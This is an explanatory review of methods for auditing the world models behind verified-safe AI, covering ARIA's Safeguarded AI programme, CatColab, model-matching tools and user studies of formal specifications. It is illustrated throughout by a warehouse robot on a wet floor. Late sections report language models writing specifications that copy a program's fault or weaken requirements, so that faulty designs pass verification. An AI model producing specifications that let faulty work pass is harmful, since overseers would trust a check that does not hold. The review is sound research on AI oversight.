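Suppose, with invented numbers, that water has no effect in world 1, where 1% of stops are long. In world 2, 5% of ordinary stops are long, and so are 95% of stops on a floor that someone has wetted. If world 1 is the true one, a test on a wetted floor is about 120 times as informative as an ordinary stop. Testing on wetted floors therefore takes fewer resources to certify the model, unless each test takes at least 120 times the resources of an ordinary stop.

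The result requires a finite list of worlds, with the outcomes and losses of every action known for each. If two worlds with opposite answers look the same whatever the agent does, certification is impossible. If the list contains no world in which water matters, the agent can certify the model as adequate without testing water.

Kandemir and Çelikok show how an agent can choose an abstraction while it acts. They use an existing algorithm called GOLF, which scores all candidate abstractions on the same target, the future reward. It keeps the reward predictions that fit the data almost as well as the best available, then acts on the most optimistic of them. Over T steps, the total reward lost grows roughly like √T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The bound on this loss depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so adding many candidates raises it only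 slightly. The proof assumes that one candidate is exactly right, that rewards depend only on that candidate's states, and that every episode starts in the same state. An optimistic agent tries things that might be dangerous, so a robot would have to explore among dummies, with a reward that penalized overruns.

### A distribution over world models

Dalrymple and colleagues note that learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. One of their proposals is to keep a probability distribution over many world models, which they call theories, instead of choosing one. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory T after data D:

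P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) P(T).

Computing this exactly is usually infeasible, so they suggest either training a neural network to sample theories with roughly the right probabilities or keeping a population of candidate programs and updating it as data arrive. Both approximations should improve with more computation. They would also favour theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error, so that people could inspect them.

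This is better than committing to model A after 40 short stops, because it keeps B in the distribution. But B's weight is only 1/42, and after 1,000 independent short stops it would be 1/1,002. The combined chance of a long stop would then be about one in a million, which would be badly wrong if the log contained no rainy days.

A probability distribution over theories can't account for a variable that every theory omits. If a theory starts with probability zero, or the system never generates it, no data can raise its probability. For example, a distribution over ten theories that disagree about payload, slope and brake wear may look suitably uncertain, even though all ten omit floor wetness and predict a short stop in a mopped aisle. If the robot then slides 2.5 m, the near-zero probability that every theory gave this result would show that the list was incomplete, but only after the slide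 had happened.

The verifier could partly solve the problem of low weights with a stricter rule that requires the policy to be safe under every theory the data haven't refuted. B's low weight would then no longer matter. Since no number of short stops can refute B, the robot would have to slow down until someone tested a wet floor. This rule follows the framework's use of sets of possibilities without probabilities. It wouldn't help with theories missing from the list, however. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover all future effects relevant to the safety specification, and the posterior probabilities can't show whether it does.

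### Matching the variables of epidemic models

Before comparing two models, an auditor has to know which of their variables mean the same thing. Epidemiologists face this problem with published disease models, which divide a population into compartments such as susceptible, infected and recovered but give those compartments different names. *Literature-based extraction of compartmental epidemiology models with MIRA* (Mohbe, Nanglo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that helps with this. The work received funding from *ASKEM*, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA to make improvements to scientific models traceable and verifiable.

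MIRA links each compartment to a term in a shared vocabulary and each process, such as infection, to a standard template. Its comparison code can then mark one element as equal to another or as a more specific version of it, and put two models' concepts in a table. An auditor comparing the standard SIR and SEIR models would see that only SEIR has a compartment for people who have caught the disease but can't yet pass it on. SIR therefore assumes that people become infectious immediately. *Analyzing the impact of modeling choices and assumptions in compartmental epidemiological models* found that the size and speed of a simulated epidemic depend critically on choices like how patients move from one stage to the next.

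Mohbe and colleagues also built a database of published models. Their search found 1,953 papers, 1,075 of them with full text available. A language model helped them convert the equations in 559 of these into MIRA models. They tested the process on 12 papers that had hand-built reference models. One measure was the number of compartments shared by the two versions divided by the number that appear in either. SIR and SEIR, for example, would score 3/4. The best extraction method had a median score of 1, so it typically recovered every compartment.

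A language model also assigns the vocabulary terms, so a mistake could match two different quantities or hide a real match. A related tool, Terarium, lets users add context to improve the matching, according to DARPA ASKEM's *Integrated HMI System*. The database doesn't yet include parameter values. Mohbe and colleagues also note that equations often don't show a model's key assumptions. For example, the basic SIR and SEIR models both assume that everyone mixes evenly. No compartment represents that assumption, so a table of differences between the two models wouldn't show it.

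For warehouse robots, a similar table could show that one supplier's model includes floor friction and another's doesn't. This comparison takes little work and doesn't require any runs on a wet floor, but it can reveal the omission only if at least one supplier included friction.

### Joining parts of two trained networks

Networks have no variable names to match, but researchers can measure whether two networks organize situations the same way. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained world models on five simulated tasks. Each model had a fixed image network, which turned pictures into numbers, and a predictor trained to forecast those numbers. The predictors had the same design, but the image networks had been trained differently. Three (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) were transformers, and the fourth, ResNet, was an older type.

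The similarity score is the share of each situation's nearest neighbours in one predictor that are also its nearest neighbours in the other. For models with transformer image networks, the score mostly rose during the first ten rounds of training. The models with ResNet stayed much less similar. Performance alone doesn't explain this difference, because in one maze the ResNet model reached the goal in 76% of trials, slightly more often than the models with the three larger versions of DINOv2.

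Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapter networks to translate between the two parts. They tested whether a planner using the combined predictor could still reach its goals. The table gives the success rates in two environments.

| First half | Second half | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
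| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

The PointMaze results suggest that the predictors represent much of the same information in forms that a small network can translate. In Wall, the combinations that started with MAE failed almost completely. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the MAE model planning less well there. That explanation seems incomplete. The intact MAE model succeeded in 56% of Wall trials, so its first half must contain much useful information that the adapters failed to pass on.

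The successes would be more convincing with a control in which one half came from an untrained predictor, since an adapter might produce some of the performance itself, as powerful alignment maps can. Planning success also doesn't show which variables the two models share. For an audit, the bigger limitation is that all the models for a task learned from the same simulator. If the simulator's data had contained no wet floors, the models could have matched perfectly without any of them representing water.

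### When agreement is evidence

How much an auditor can conclude from two models agreeing depends on whether their errors share a cause. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of being wrong about whether a stop will be long or short. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or about 1.2%. If both would be wrong for the same reason, such as a shared log that contains no wet floors, the chance is still 10%, the same as with one model.

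Real pairs of models fall somewhere in between, and the experiments suggest that shared errors are common. The two world models that Letcher and colleagues extracted from different agents shared nearly all of their error. Li and colleagues' models were most alike when their image networks had similar designs, so some of the similarity may come from the design rather than the world. The theorem on natural latents gives a reason to expect good models to share certain variables, but only if their predictions about the observations already agree.

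Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the models come from separate teams that used different data and lists of possible variables. Even then, an auditor will usually learn more from the cases where the models disagree, because she can choose her next experiment from them. Models A and B make almost the same prediction for another stop in ordinary conditions, so a 41st short stop would only move the evidence from 41:1 to 42:1. On a freshly wetted floor, A predicts a short stop and B a long one, so a single test would refute one of them.

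## Modelling languages meant for people to read: what the designs provide

Two robot models would be easier to compare or audit if engineers wrote both in one language that made them declare every variable, its granularity and its causal links. ARIA, the British agency where Dalrymple set up the Safeguarded AI programme, is paying mathematicians and programmers to design such a language. The evidence so far, which consists of programme documents, design notes and prototypes, shows what the designers want people to be able to express, but not whether an auditor using the language would notice a missing variable.

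### What ARIA asked for in 2024

In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, the agency asked for languages in which teams of people, and later AI systems, could write world models, safety specifications, neural controllers and proofs. It wanted one framework to cover most of the notations that scientists already use. A model of a whole warehouse might need four of them:

- a *Petri net*, in which tokens move between places whenever a transition fires, for pallets going from the loading bay to the shelves;
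- a differential equation for the robot's speed as it brakes;
- a Markov decision process for its choice of actions;
- a structural causal model for what happens when someone mops a floor or switches on a lamp.

Engineers who keep related models in separate programs can lose track of an assumption that connects them. For example, the timings in a Petri net might depend on every stop taking half a second, while the braking model is in another file.

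ARIA therefore asked for ways to join models of different kinds. A model could switch between modes, such as a dry shift and a wet one. Two models could run side by side and be required to match on whatever they share, as when a cleaning model and a braking model both include the floor in aisle seven. Or one model's output could set another's parameter, as when a loading model supplies the payload. Joining models could expose an omission, but in the floor example only if someone has written a cleaning model. An engineer who then tries to pass the floor's condition to the braking model will find no input for it.

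The agency also wanted version control, so that a small change to one component requires only small changes to the whole model and its proofs. If an engineer moves the boundary between "wet" and "dry", she should have to recheck the proof about stopping distance but perhaps not one about battery life.

### Sets of distributions

People often know that something can happen without knowing how often. ARIA wanted models to express this ignorance as well as probability, and suggested *credal sets* as a baseline. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning it contains every mixture of any two of its members.

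Suppose the engineers know only that the chance of a wet floor at any stop is at most 10%. Their credal set contains every distribution in which that chance is between 0 and 10%. At 2 m/s the robot overruns whenever the floor is wet and never when it is dry, so the chance of an overrun has the same range, and the verifier must use 10%. It only has to check the two ends of the range, because the worst case is always at one of them. A reader couldn't tell whether a single figure of 5% was measured or guessed. The range shows how uncertain the engineers are, and a safety officer can dispute its upper end.

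Over several stops, the answer also depends on how the stops are related.

| What the engineers assume about ten stops | Highest possible chance of at least one overrun |
|---|---|
| The stops are independent | 65% |
| The floor stays wet or dry for all ten | 10% |
| Nothing about how the stops are related | 100% |

In the last row, the ten overruns could be possibilities that never occur together, so their chances add up. A readable language therefore has to show both the range for each stop and what the author assumed about dependence.

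Kolly and Segerie explained an early version of Dalrymple's plan in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*. The plan relied on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning with sets of distributions. They pointed out that such sets help with known unknowns but not with facts that nobody has considered. They also worried that experts would struggle to check models built on such abstract mathematics, and reported Vanessa Kosoy's claim that only three people in the world fully understood her work on infra-Bayesianism. Most auditors could read a range from 0 to 10% without knowing the theory, but they would have to trust the software to handle such ranges correctly.

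### Turning an abstraction into a claim that software can check

ARIA wanted engineers to be able to state how two models are related and have software verify the statement. It listed three relations: exact simulation, sound coarse-graining (called sound abstraction in the earlier theory), and approximation within a bounded distance. The table shows how an engineer could use each to relate a simplified robot model to a more detailed one.

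| Relation | Claim about the robot at 2 m/s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation | Leaving out paint colour changes no prediction | True if nothing else in the detailed model depends on colour |
| Exact simulation | Leaving out the floor changes no prediction | False, because wet and dry floors give different stops |
| Sound coarse-graining | A deceleration of 0.8 to 4 m/s² covers every floor | True if the detailed model has no floor outside that range |
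| Sound coarse-graining | A deceleration of 4 m/s² covers every floor | False, because one stop takes 2.5 m |
| Bounded approximation | Treating every wet floor as 0.8 m/s² changes stops by at most 12 cm | True if wet floors allow 0.80 to 0.84 m/s² |

An engineer who leaves the floor out of an ordinary program may leave no record of doing so. Here she would have to choose a claim about how the simple model relates to the detailed one, and the software could refute it by producing a situation in which the two differ. An approximation claim also lets people reuse proofs. If the simple model's stopping distance is always within 5 cm of the detailed model's, a proof that the robot stops within 1.9 m in the simple model shows that it stops within 1.95 m in the detailed one.

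Readers need to know which distance the claim uses, though. ARIA suggested the Hausdorff–Kantorovich distance. The Kantorovich distance between two probability distributions is the smallest average amount by which outcomes must shift to turn one into the other. Suppose every stop takes 0.5 m in the simple model, but one in twenty takes 2.5 m in the detailed one. Then a twentieth of the stops must shift by 2 m, so the distance is 0.1 m. An engineer could truthfully certify that the simple model, which leaves out the floor, is accurate to 0.1 m on this measure.

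The Hausdorff part extends the measure to sets of distributions. It finds the distance from each distribution in either set to the nearest one in the other set, and takes the largest. If the detailed model allows any chance of a wet floor from 0 to 100%, one of its distributions has every stop at 2.5 m, and the distance rises to 2 m. The measure therefore reveals the hazard only if the detailed model allows wet floors to be common.

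Like refinement from counterexamples, though, all of these checks rely on the detailed model, which may itself leave out wet floors.

### The change of course in 2025 and 2026

ARIA's project directory, *Safeguarded AI*, lists 22 funded theory projects, 15 active and 7 closed. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) reports that Dalrymple narrowed the plan in November 2025. The programme would concentrate on a software core, a general theory of how systems combine, and some example applications, instead of merging many teams' formalisms. A group of the theorists was to write a 300-page account of the whole framework by September 2026.

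Later that month, ARIA cancelled the programme's separate machine-learning work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought these models could soon do much of the work he had planned to pay a specialised team to do.

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the new plan in May 2026, after succeeding Dalrymple as programme director. She moved the £18 million for machine learning to modelling and verification tools, and chose cybersecurity as the first application. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, because she thought it less likely that countries would agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through verified safeguards. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the main page for the £59 million programme, the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for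 physical applications. Existing projects continue, including one whose team interviewed more than 80 drug supply chain workers and modelled the processes they described.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because the need is urgent and the results come quickly. But it is a poor test of whether people can find a missing physical variable. Engineers can compare an abstract model of a firewall, Dalrymple's preferred first example, with the firewall's code. No one has the equivalent of source code for a warehouse. (Software models can omit physical variables too. A model of an encryption program that leaves out running time can't show that the timing reveals the key.)

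### Models stored for AI agents

ARIA's 2024 call put teams of people first and AI systems later as users of the language, and Kolly and Segerie expected people to check the world model line by line. Ammann now expects AI agents to be the heaviest users. She wants to store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, so that many agents can search and change them in parallel.

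These aims don't have to conflict. Software can turn one stored structure into a diagram for a warehouse manager and equations for an engineer. It can also describe a change as "stopping distance no longer depends on the floor", which is easier to understand than a list of altered lines. However, the reader then approves a view of the model instead of the model itself. If the view omits a variable or rounds 0.8 m/s² to 1, she has approved an inaccurate description, so the software that produces the view needs checking as carefully as the software that checks the proofs.

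Size is a harder problem. Ammann wants tools that can handle models and proofs several orders of magnitude larger than today's. Reading a model with a million declarations, at ten seconds each, would take one person about 2,800 hours, or 70 working weeks. Software would therefore have to select what people look at. Ammann wants it to flag the decisions that need human judgement, and wants auditing tools to reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

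A program can look for edge cases and counterexamples using only the model and the specification. Hidden assumptions are harder to find, because nothing in the model shows that a variable is missing. A language model might be good at suggesting what is missing. However, Ammann presents these tools as goals and gives no results for them.

Some supporting software exists. *Safeguarded AI* (Vilkinsons, 2026) describes the work of Vilkinsons's company, HASH, which leads the programme's research on how people and AI work together. HASH's work includes Petrinaut, an editor and simulator for Petri nets, and SemType, an open registry of shared definitions for data. Ink & Switch's *Tenfold* introduces GAIOS, a platform intended to connect the different teams' modelling tools and add version control.

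Little seems to have come out since May 2026. In July, *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) presented work on connecting one of the modelling tools to physics simulation software. The 300-page account does not seem to be public yet, and none of the teams seems to have reported an audit in which someone used these tools to find a missing variable.

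### A braking diagram in CatColab

That modelling tool, CatColab, is a web application from the Topos Institute, a research organization whose British branch gets most of its money from ARIA (*Safeguarded AI Meeting*, 2025). The user first picks a *logic*, which determines what kinds of element a model can contain, and then builds a model in it (Topos Institute, *CatColab*). Simulations and other analyses are separate from the model. As of Topos Institute's *CatColab 0.2* (2025), users could choose a logic but not modify one.

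Choosing a logic is also choosing an abstraction. *ModelCollab* describes similar software that includes *causal loop diagrams*, in which the author draws arrows between variables and can mark each one plus or minus. For the robot, water reduces grip and grip reduces stopping distance. The two minus signs multiply to a plus, so water increases stopping distance. The author has to declare the direction and sign of each effect, but the diagram can't show whether water adds 2 cm or 2 m to the stopping distance.

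A small Petri net for a fleet of robots could have three places, "moving robots", "stopped robots" and "floor", and one transition, "brake". Arrows go from "moving robots" and "floor" to "brake", and from "brake" to "stopped robots" and "floor". The arrow back to "floor" is there because braking needs the floor but doesn't use it up. Topos Institute's *Extending mass-action semantics, Part 2* (2026) has a diagram of the same shape for a chemical reaction with a catalyst.

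The types force the author to declare each place before connecting it, and to declare what every transition takes in and puts out. If she leaves out the arrow from "floor" to "brake", a reader can see that the floor has no effect on braking in this model. CatColab also derives the equations from the diagram, so the two can't disagree. Under its usual rule, *mass action*, a transition's rate is proportional to the product of its inputs. With m moving robots, s stopped robots and a floor variable f, the most flexible version gives

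dm/dt = −κ₁mf, ds/dt = ρ₁mf, df/dt = (ρ₂ − κ₂)mf,

where each κ is a rate of consumption and each ρ a rate of production. The floor stays the same only if ρ₂ = κ₂. Otherwise each stop uses up some floor or creates more, which no one could tell from the arrows alone. CatColab also has a stricter setting that gives each transition a single rate, which rules this out.

Mass action also assumes that a moving robot's chance of stopping in the next instant doesn't depend on how long it has been braking. If the rates are set so that the average stop on a dry floor takes half a second, as it should, 1.8% of the robots are still moving after two seconds, when real robots would all have stopped. The diagram also doesn't include distances, so an engineer needs a different logic to prove that a robot stops within 2 m.

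Finally, the types don't define "floor". CatColab uses the name only to identify a place, so replacing "floor" with "lamp" throughout would change the labels but not the equations. The word could mean the depth of the water, the friction of the surface or a cleaner's opinion that it looks wet, and the model doesn't specify whether damp concrete counts as dry. Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) accepts that people will always need some informal reasoning to interpret what a computer produces. CatColab lets modellers add explanatory text, and a registry like SemType could supply a shared definition. An auditor could test either by asking two people to classify the same ten floors and checking whether they agree.

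### Redrawing a published model

Hosgood (2026), in *Extending mass-action semantics, Part 1*, shows that drawing such a diagram can reveal an ambiguity in a model's equations. Hosgood, who isn't a biologist, tried to rebuild a model of the immune response to a respiratory virus as a diagram, using its six published equations. In the equations, infected cells die, produce more virus, and produce signalling proteins called interferons, all at rates proportional to the number of infected cells. These could be one process, two or three, and all five ways of grouping them give the same equations. To draw the diagram, Hosgood had to choose one grouping. He treated the processes as separate but said he didn't know whether this was right.

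The choice would matter if someone intervened. If a drug blocked the process that makes new virus, the three-process diagram would predict that infected cells keep dying at the same rate, while the one-process diagram would predict that they stop dying. A diagram can therefore record causal structure that the equations leave out. But a guess looks the same as an established fact in the diagram, so an auditor has to ask what evidence supports each grouping.

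The notation also couldn't express everything in the equations. One term, m₁V(1 − B), describes B-cells that multiply in response to the virus V, but more slowly as their level B approaches 1. Hosgood could label an arrow with the changing rate m₁(1 − B), which would break his rule that rates are constant, or split the term into m₁V and −m₁VB, which would make one self-limiting process look like two unrelated ones. He marked this term and another with warning signs, but he left out a smoothing term that was one of the original paper's innovations, and nothing in the diagram shows that it is missing.

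Hosgood repeatedly reversed arrows, swapped labels and overlooked terms while drawing his diagrams. He also made errors when he converted them back into equations to check them. Some mistakes seem to remain in the published post. In his first small example, the signs are the opposite of what his own rule gives, and two of the diagrams for infected cells swap the production rates of virus and interferon. These diagrams have only a handful of boxes, and authors will presumably make more mistakes in larger ones. CatColab now derives equations from this kind of diagram automatically, which should make these errors easier to catch, but it can't check whether the author grouped the processes correctly.

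### Leaving human behaviour open

A model of people that is simple enough to read will probably predict them badly, so Dalrymple and colleagues would list what people might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier can prove less as more possible actions are added to the list.

For example, suppose the model allows a person to step into the robot's path at any distance of d or more and then stand still. If the robot reacts instantly and decelerates at rate a, it provably stops in time at speeds up to √(2ad).

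| Closest distance at which a person may appear | Top speed on a dry floor | Top speed on a wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 4.0 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| 1 m | 2.8 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.9 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.9 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row makes no assumption about how close people can appear. With a credal set, the engineers could compromise by allowing any distance but assuming that a person appears within 1 m on at most one trip in a thousand. If the fleet makes 1,000 trips a day, this still allows one such encounter a day on average, so they would need a much lower limit and data to justify it.

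In a forum discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic raised the same problem for software. A cautious world model that can't distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered security flaw would block all code from running. The critic argued that a model able to distinguish them might need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI it is supposed to check. A defender replied that the model only has to predict the variables in the safety specification, just as engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling everything about the climate. The critic answered that these variables can depend on almost anything, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything else.

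Who is right seems to depend on the specification. The bridge is manageable because the earthquake affects it only through the shaking, whatever caused the earthquake. Similarly, a person may step out for any number of reasons, but only her distance and movement affect whether the robot can stop in time. A specification about a society may have no such short list of variables. Suppose an AI gives financial advice and must not cause a bank run. If the model allows every customer to withdraw money at any time, a run is possible whatever the AI does, so the verifier can't prove that even giving no advice is safe.

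Ammann wants specifications that can limit the probability of harm *relative to doing nothing*, which would avoid blaming the AI for runs that would have happened anyway. But if the model places no limits on people's behaviour in either case, the chance of a run could be 0 without the advice and 1 with it. To prove anything useful, the engineers would have to assume a limit on how much the advice can change what people do, and that assumption would need evidence.

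## Studies of whether people can check a formal model

A readable modelling language helps an auditor only if she reads the models correctly. Researchers often assume that she will. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that call temporal logic specifications interpretable. None included an experiment in which anyone but the paper's own authors had to interpret a specification. Siu told MIT News that claims of interpretability deserve the same scrutiny as claims that a system is accurate.

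### Judging whether a set of rules is safe

Siu and his colleagues then ran such an experiment, using *signal temporal logic* (STL), a notation for rules about how quantities may change over time. In STL, G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". For the warehouse robot, the rule

G_[0,60] (wet → v ≤ 1.7)

means that at every moment in the next 60 seconds, if the floor is wet, the speed v is at most 1.7 m/s.

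Participants saw a grid on which a blue team plays capture the flag. Blue wins by bringing a flag home without running into any of the red players, who never move. A specification next to the grid limited which plans blue could make. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeys the specification wins, some of those plans lose, or no plan can obey it. An auditor similarly has to decide whether a set of rules excludes every bad outcome.

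The 62 participants were adults from a general volunteer pool and from formal-methods research groups. Thirteen were familiar with formal methods. After some practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. The specification appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer.

Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have given 33%, but always answering "valid" would have given about 50%, because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

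Participants usually recognized a valid specification, but when a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. These errors are a problem for audits because a specification that allows a losing plan is missing a rule that would exclude it. Participants overlooked these omissions even though they knew all the rules of the game and could see the whole board.

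Participants preferred the English text, but neither the format nor the length of the specification (17 to 49 symbols) made a significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't fully explain their errors. People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher (rank correlation 0.28). However, the 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong, and the others were only slightly more confident when they were right. A safety officer should therefore not rely on a reviewer's confidence.

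The training was short, the game was new to everyone, and a wrong answer had little consequence, so the 45% may not carry over to professional audits. The tendency to approve too often is better supported. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers who knew a related logic judged whether a single run satisfied a formula. Those participants did better overall, but they also had more trouble when the run and the formula didn't match.

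Other experiments that Siu and colleagues describe suggest that readable names can mislead people. When a specification referred to real things, trained computer scientists tended to reason from what they knew about those things instead of from the logic. Someone who sees a variable called "floor" in a braking model might assume that the model predicts longer stops on wet floors, without checking.

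Better teaching doesn't seem to be an easy fix. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, tested active learning, a standard teaching method in which people work through the material themselves, but overall accuracy was still not high. The original study recommends asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is, and showing example runs alongside the rules.

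### Explaining counterexamples to engineers at Bosch

One kind of example run is a counterexample from a *model checker*, a type of verifier. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) examines how well automotive engineers at Bosch understand such results.

In an initial survey of 41 engineers, all with some experience of formal methods, 73% said that finding inconsistencies between specifications was at least slightly hard. Of the 11 self-described experts, five found formal notation hard to understand and three found it easy. Even so, 34 of the 41 engineers thought formal methods were at least probably usable in real development. One difficulty they named was that industrial models are often incomplete. A safety engineer also pointed out that making specifications consistent doesn't help if they are wrong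 to begin with.

In a later experiment, thirteen engineers had to find where the requirements for a system's parts did not together guarantee the requirement for the whole system. In the first test they used raw model-checker output for an airbag system, which was a long logical formula and a list of variable values at each step. They then watched a video about a new kind of explanation and used one to analyse a power-steering system. The explanation named the conflicting requirements in near-English, marked the step where the run went wrong and gave the value they should have expected there.

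| Number of engineers, out of 13, who | Airbag, raw output | Power steering, explanation |
|---|---|---|
| found all the inconsistent requirements | 4 | 9 |
| found only some of them | 1 | 4 |
| found at least some and gave the right reason | 4 | 11 |
| found at least some and proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |
| felt confident that they understood the problem | 6 | 13 |

The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Five people found at least some of the inconsistent requirements in the first test and everyone did in the second, so eight people improved and nobody got worse. If improving and getting worse were equally likely, there would be a 1 in 128 chance that all eight changes would go the same way.

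However, the study had no control group, so practice on the first test could account for part of the gain. The two tests also used different systems, and the fault in the second may have been easier to spot. Giving half of the engineers raw output both times would have shown the effect of practice, and swapping the systems for half of them would have shown the effect of the system. Kaleeswaran and colleagues did neither because they expected to find too few engineers at Bosch who knew formal methods. Their result is more credible because the steering system was the more complex of the two and because they had highlighted the inconsistent requirements in the raw output as well.

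That highlighting also shows how narrow the task was, since in both tests the model checker had already found the fault and the engineers only had to understand it. If a braking model had no floor variable, a model checker would find no fault to explain.

### Whether AI-written specifications mean what people asked for

If a language model writes the specification, someone also has to check that it matches the original request. In a report on a seminar about specifications, Chechik, Kang and colleagues note that little is understood about how to do this. Two studies from late 2026 measured how often language models get the specification wrong, but neither tested whether people would notice the errors.

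Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, had a recent Claude model translate English requirements for four hardware designs into logical properties that a prover can check. All 98 translations were well-formed, but only 44 (45%) matched the intended meaning. The others differed in timing, in conditions or in how they resolved conflicts between requirements. Shashank had planted contradictions and ambiguities in the requirements, so the match rate may be higher for ordinary requirements. A prover that relied on the translations certified designs as correct in 56 (23%) of the 244 cases where a design violated a requirement.

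In one case, the requirements told users of a data queue not to add items when it was full. The language model turned this instruction into an assumption, so the proof didn't cover users who ignored it. Similarly, if a warehouse rule that nobody may walk in a wet aisle became an assumption, the proof of the robot's safety would not cover a person who walked there anyway.

As a remedy, Shashank proposes having two language models translate each requirement independently and comparing the results. All 45 disagreements in the hardware study exposed a real error. When the two models agreed, they were right nine times and wrong twice. The software turns each disagreement into a concrete example and asks whoever wrote the requirements which outcome they meant. Judging an example should be easier than reading a formula, but Shashank didn't test this on people.

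The software also found a requirement missing from Shashank's own reference version. It searched for two behaviours that satisfy every requirement and share the same history and inputs but have different outputs. This method can catch an omission that leaves an outcome undecided, but it would miss the omission of the robot's floor, because a model without a floor variable can still determine every outcome it describes.

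A language model can also copy errors from a program into the specification meant to check it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three language models 903 faulty C programs, each with a description of what the program should do, and asked for specifications without mentioning the faults. A specification faithful to the description should make verification fail.

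| Language model | Specifications with valid syntax | Faithful to the description | Copied the program's error | Too weak to expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 222 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 235 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 219 | 36 | 33 |

The remaining specifications were wrong in some other way or impossible to classify. Each language model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Specifications that copied the program's error made up 4% to 10% of the valid ones. These are dangerous because they let the faulty program pass. For example, given the requirement "stop within 2 m on any floor" and a program that always returns 0.5 m, a language model might specify that the answer must be 0.5 m.

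These figures are rough because Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications automatically by running test cases, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgement. They also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so current models with reasoning turned on would probably do better. Letting the models revise their specifications, with feedback from the verifier and a second language model as judge, raised the share of faulty programs with a faithful specification from 25% to 29%. For GPT-5.5, the share peaked after one round of revision and then fell.

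### Finding assumptions that nobody wrote down

A faithful translation can still leave out the floor if the original requirement doesn't mention it. *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) presents a tool that looks for such gaps. The paper defines a requirement's hidden assumptions as everything that must hold for a correct implementation but that the requirement doesn't state. The tool flags words that seem to need explaining, uses a language model to identify the assumptions behind each one, and offers an analyst several ways to make them explicit. For a system that must respond "quickly", it might suggest "within 200 ms".

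In the test, 81% of the assumptions that the tool reported matched one on a reference list, and the tool found 78% of those on the list. A simple search for vague words scored 41% and 53%. But a language model had written the reference list too, so the 78% is a share of the assumptions that one language model listed, and the test can't show any that both the tool and the list missed.

The tool also ties each assumption to a word in the requirement. "The robot stops within 2 m" has no word about floors, so the tool would find the problem only if it flagged "stops" and the language model then suggested water. That seems quite possible, since wet floors are a familiar hazard. An auditor could use such a tool, alongside the robot's manual, to collect candidate variables with little effort. Singh and colleagues asked practitioners to rate how relevant, clear and useful the suggestions were, but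 did not ask them to search for hidden assumptions with and without the tool.

### An experiment on missing variables

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which people had to find a variable missing from a world model, or two states that it wrongly merges. The user study in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) comes closest. A robot arm that has learned a task but gets one feature of the scene wrong, such as a person or a laptop, asks people to demonstrate the task. It may ask without explanation, first show what it would do, or name the feature it gets wrong. In the last case, the robot has already found the error, so people only have to help correct it.

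A direct experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could write a dozen small models of warehouse robots and make faulty copies of each, with one planted fault per copy:

- a missing variable, such as a braking model with no floor;
- a wrong merge, such as one that files damp concrete under "dry";
- a missing link, such as one that tracks the floor but uses it only to predict wheel wear.

Each reader would see one version of every model, intact about half the time, with a description of the warehouse and the safety requirement. Readers would describe in their own words anything the model leaves out or merges that could affect whether the robot is safe. A multiple-choice list would reveal the floor as a possible answer. The programs that passed their acceptance tests despite an omitted rule could supply further cases.

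The researchers would assign readers at random to groups that get different help.

| Help besides the model | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| None | How much people find by reading alone |
| Ordinary runs of the model | Whether examples of any kind help |
| Runs in which the model breaks the requirement or comes closest to it | Whether a verifier's output helps |
| A recorded stop that the model does not allow | Whether people can work out the cause of a mismatch |
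| The manual's list of factors that affect braking | Whether a checklist does as well as any of these |

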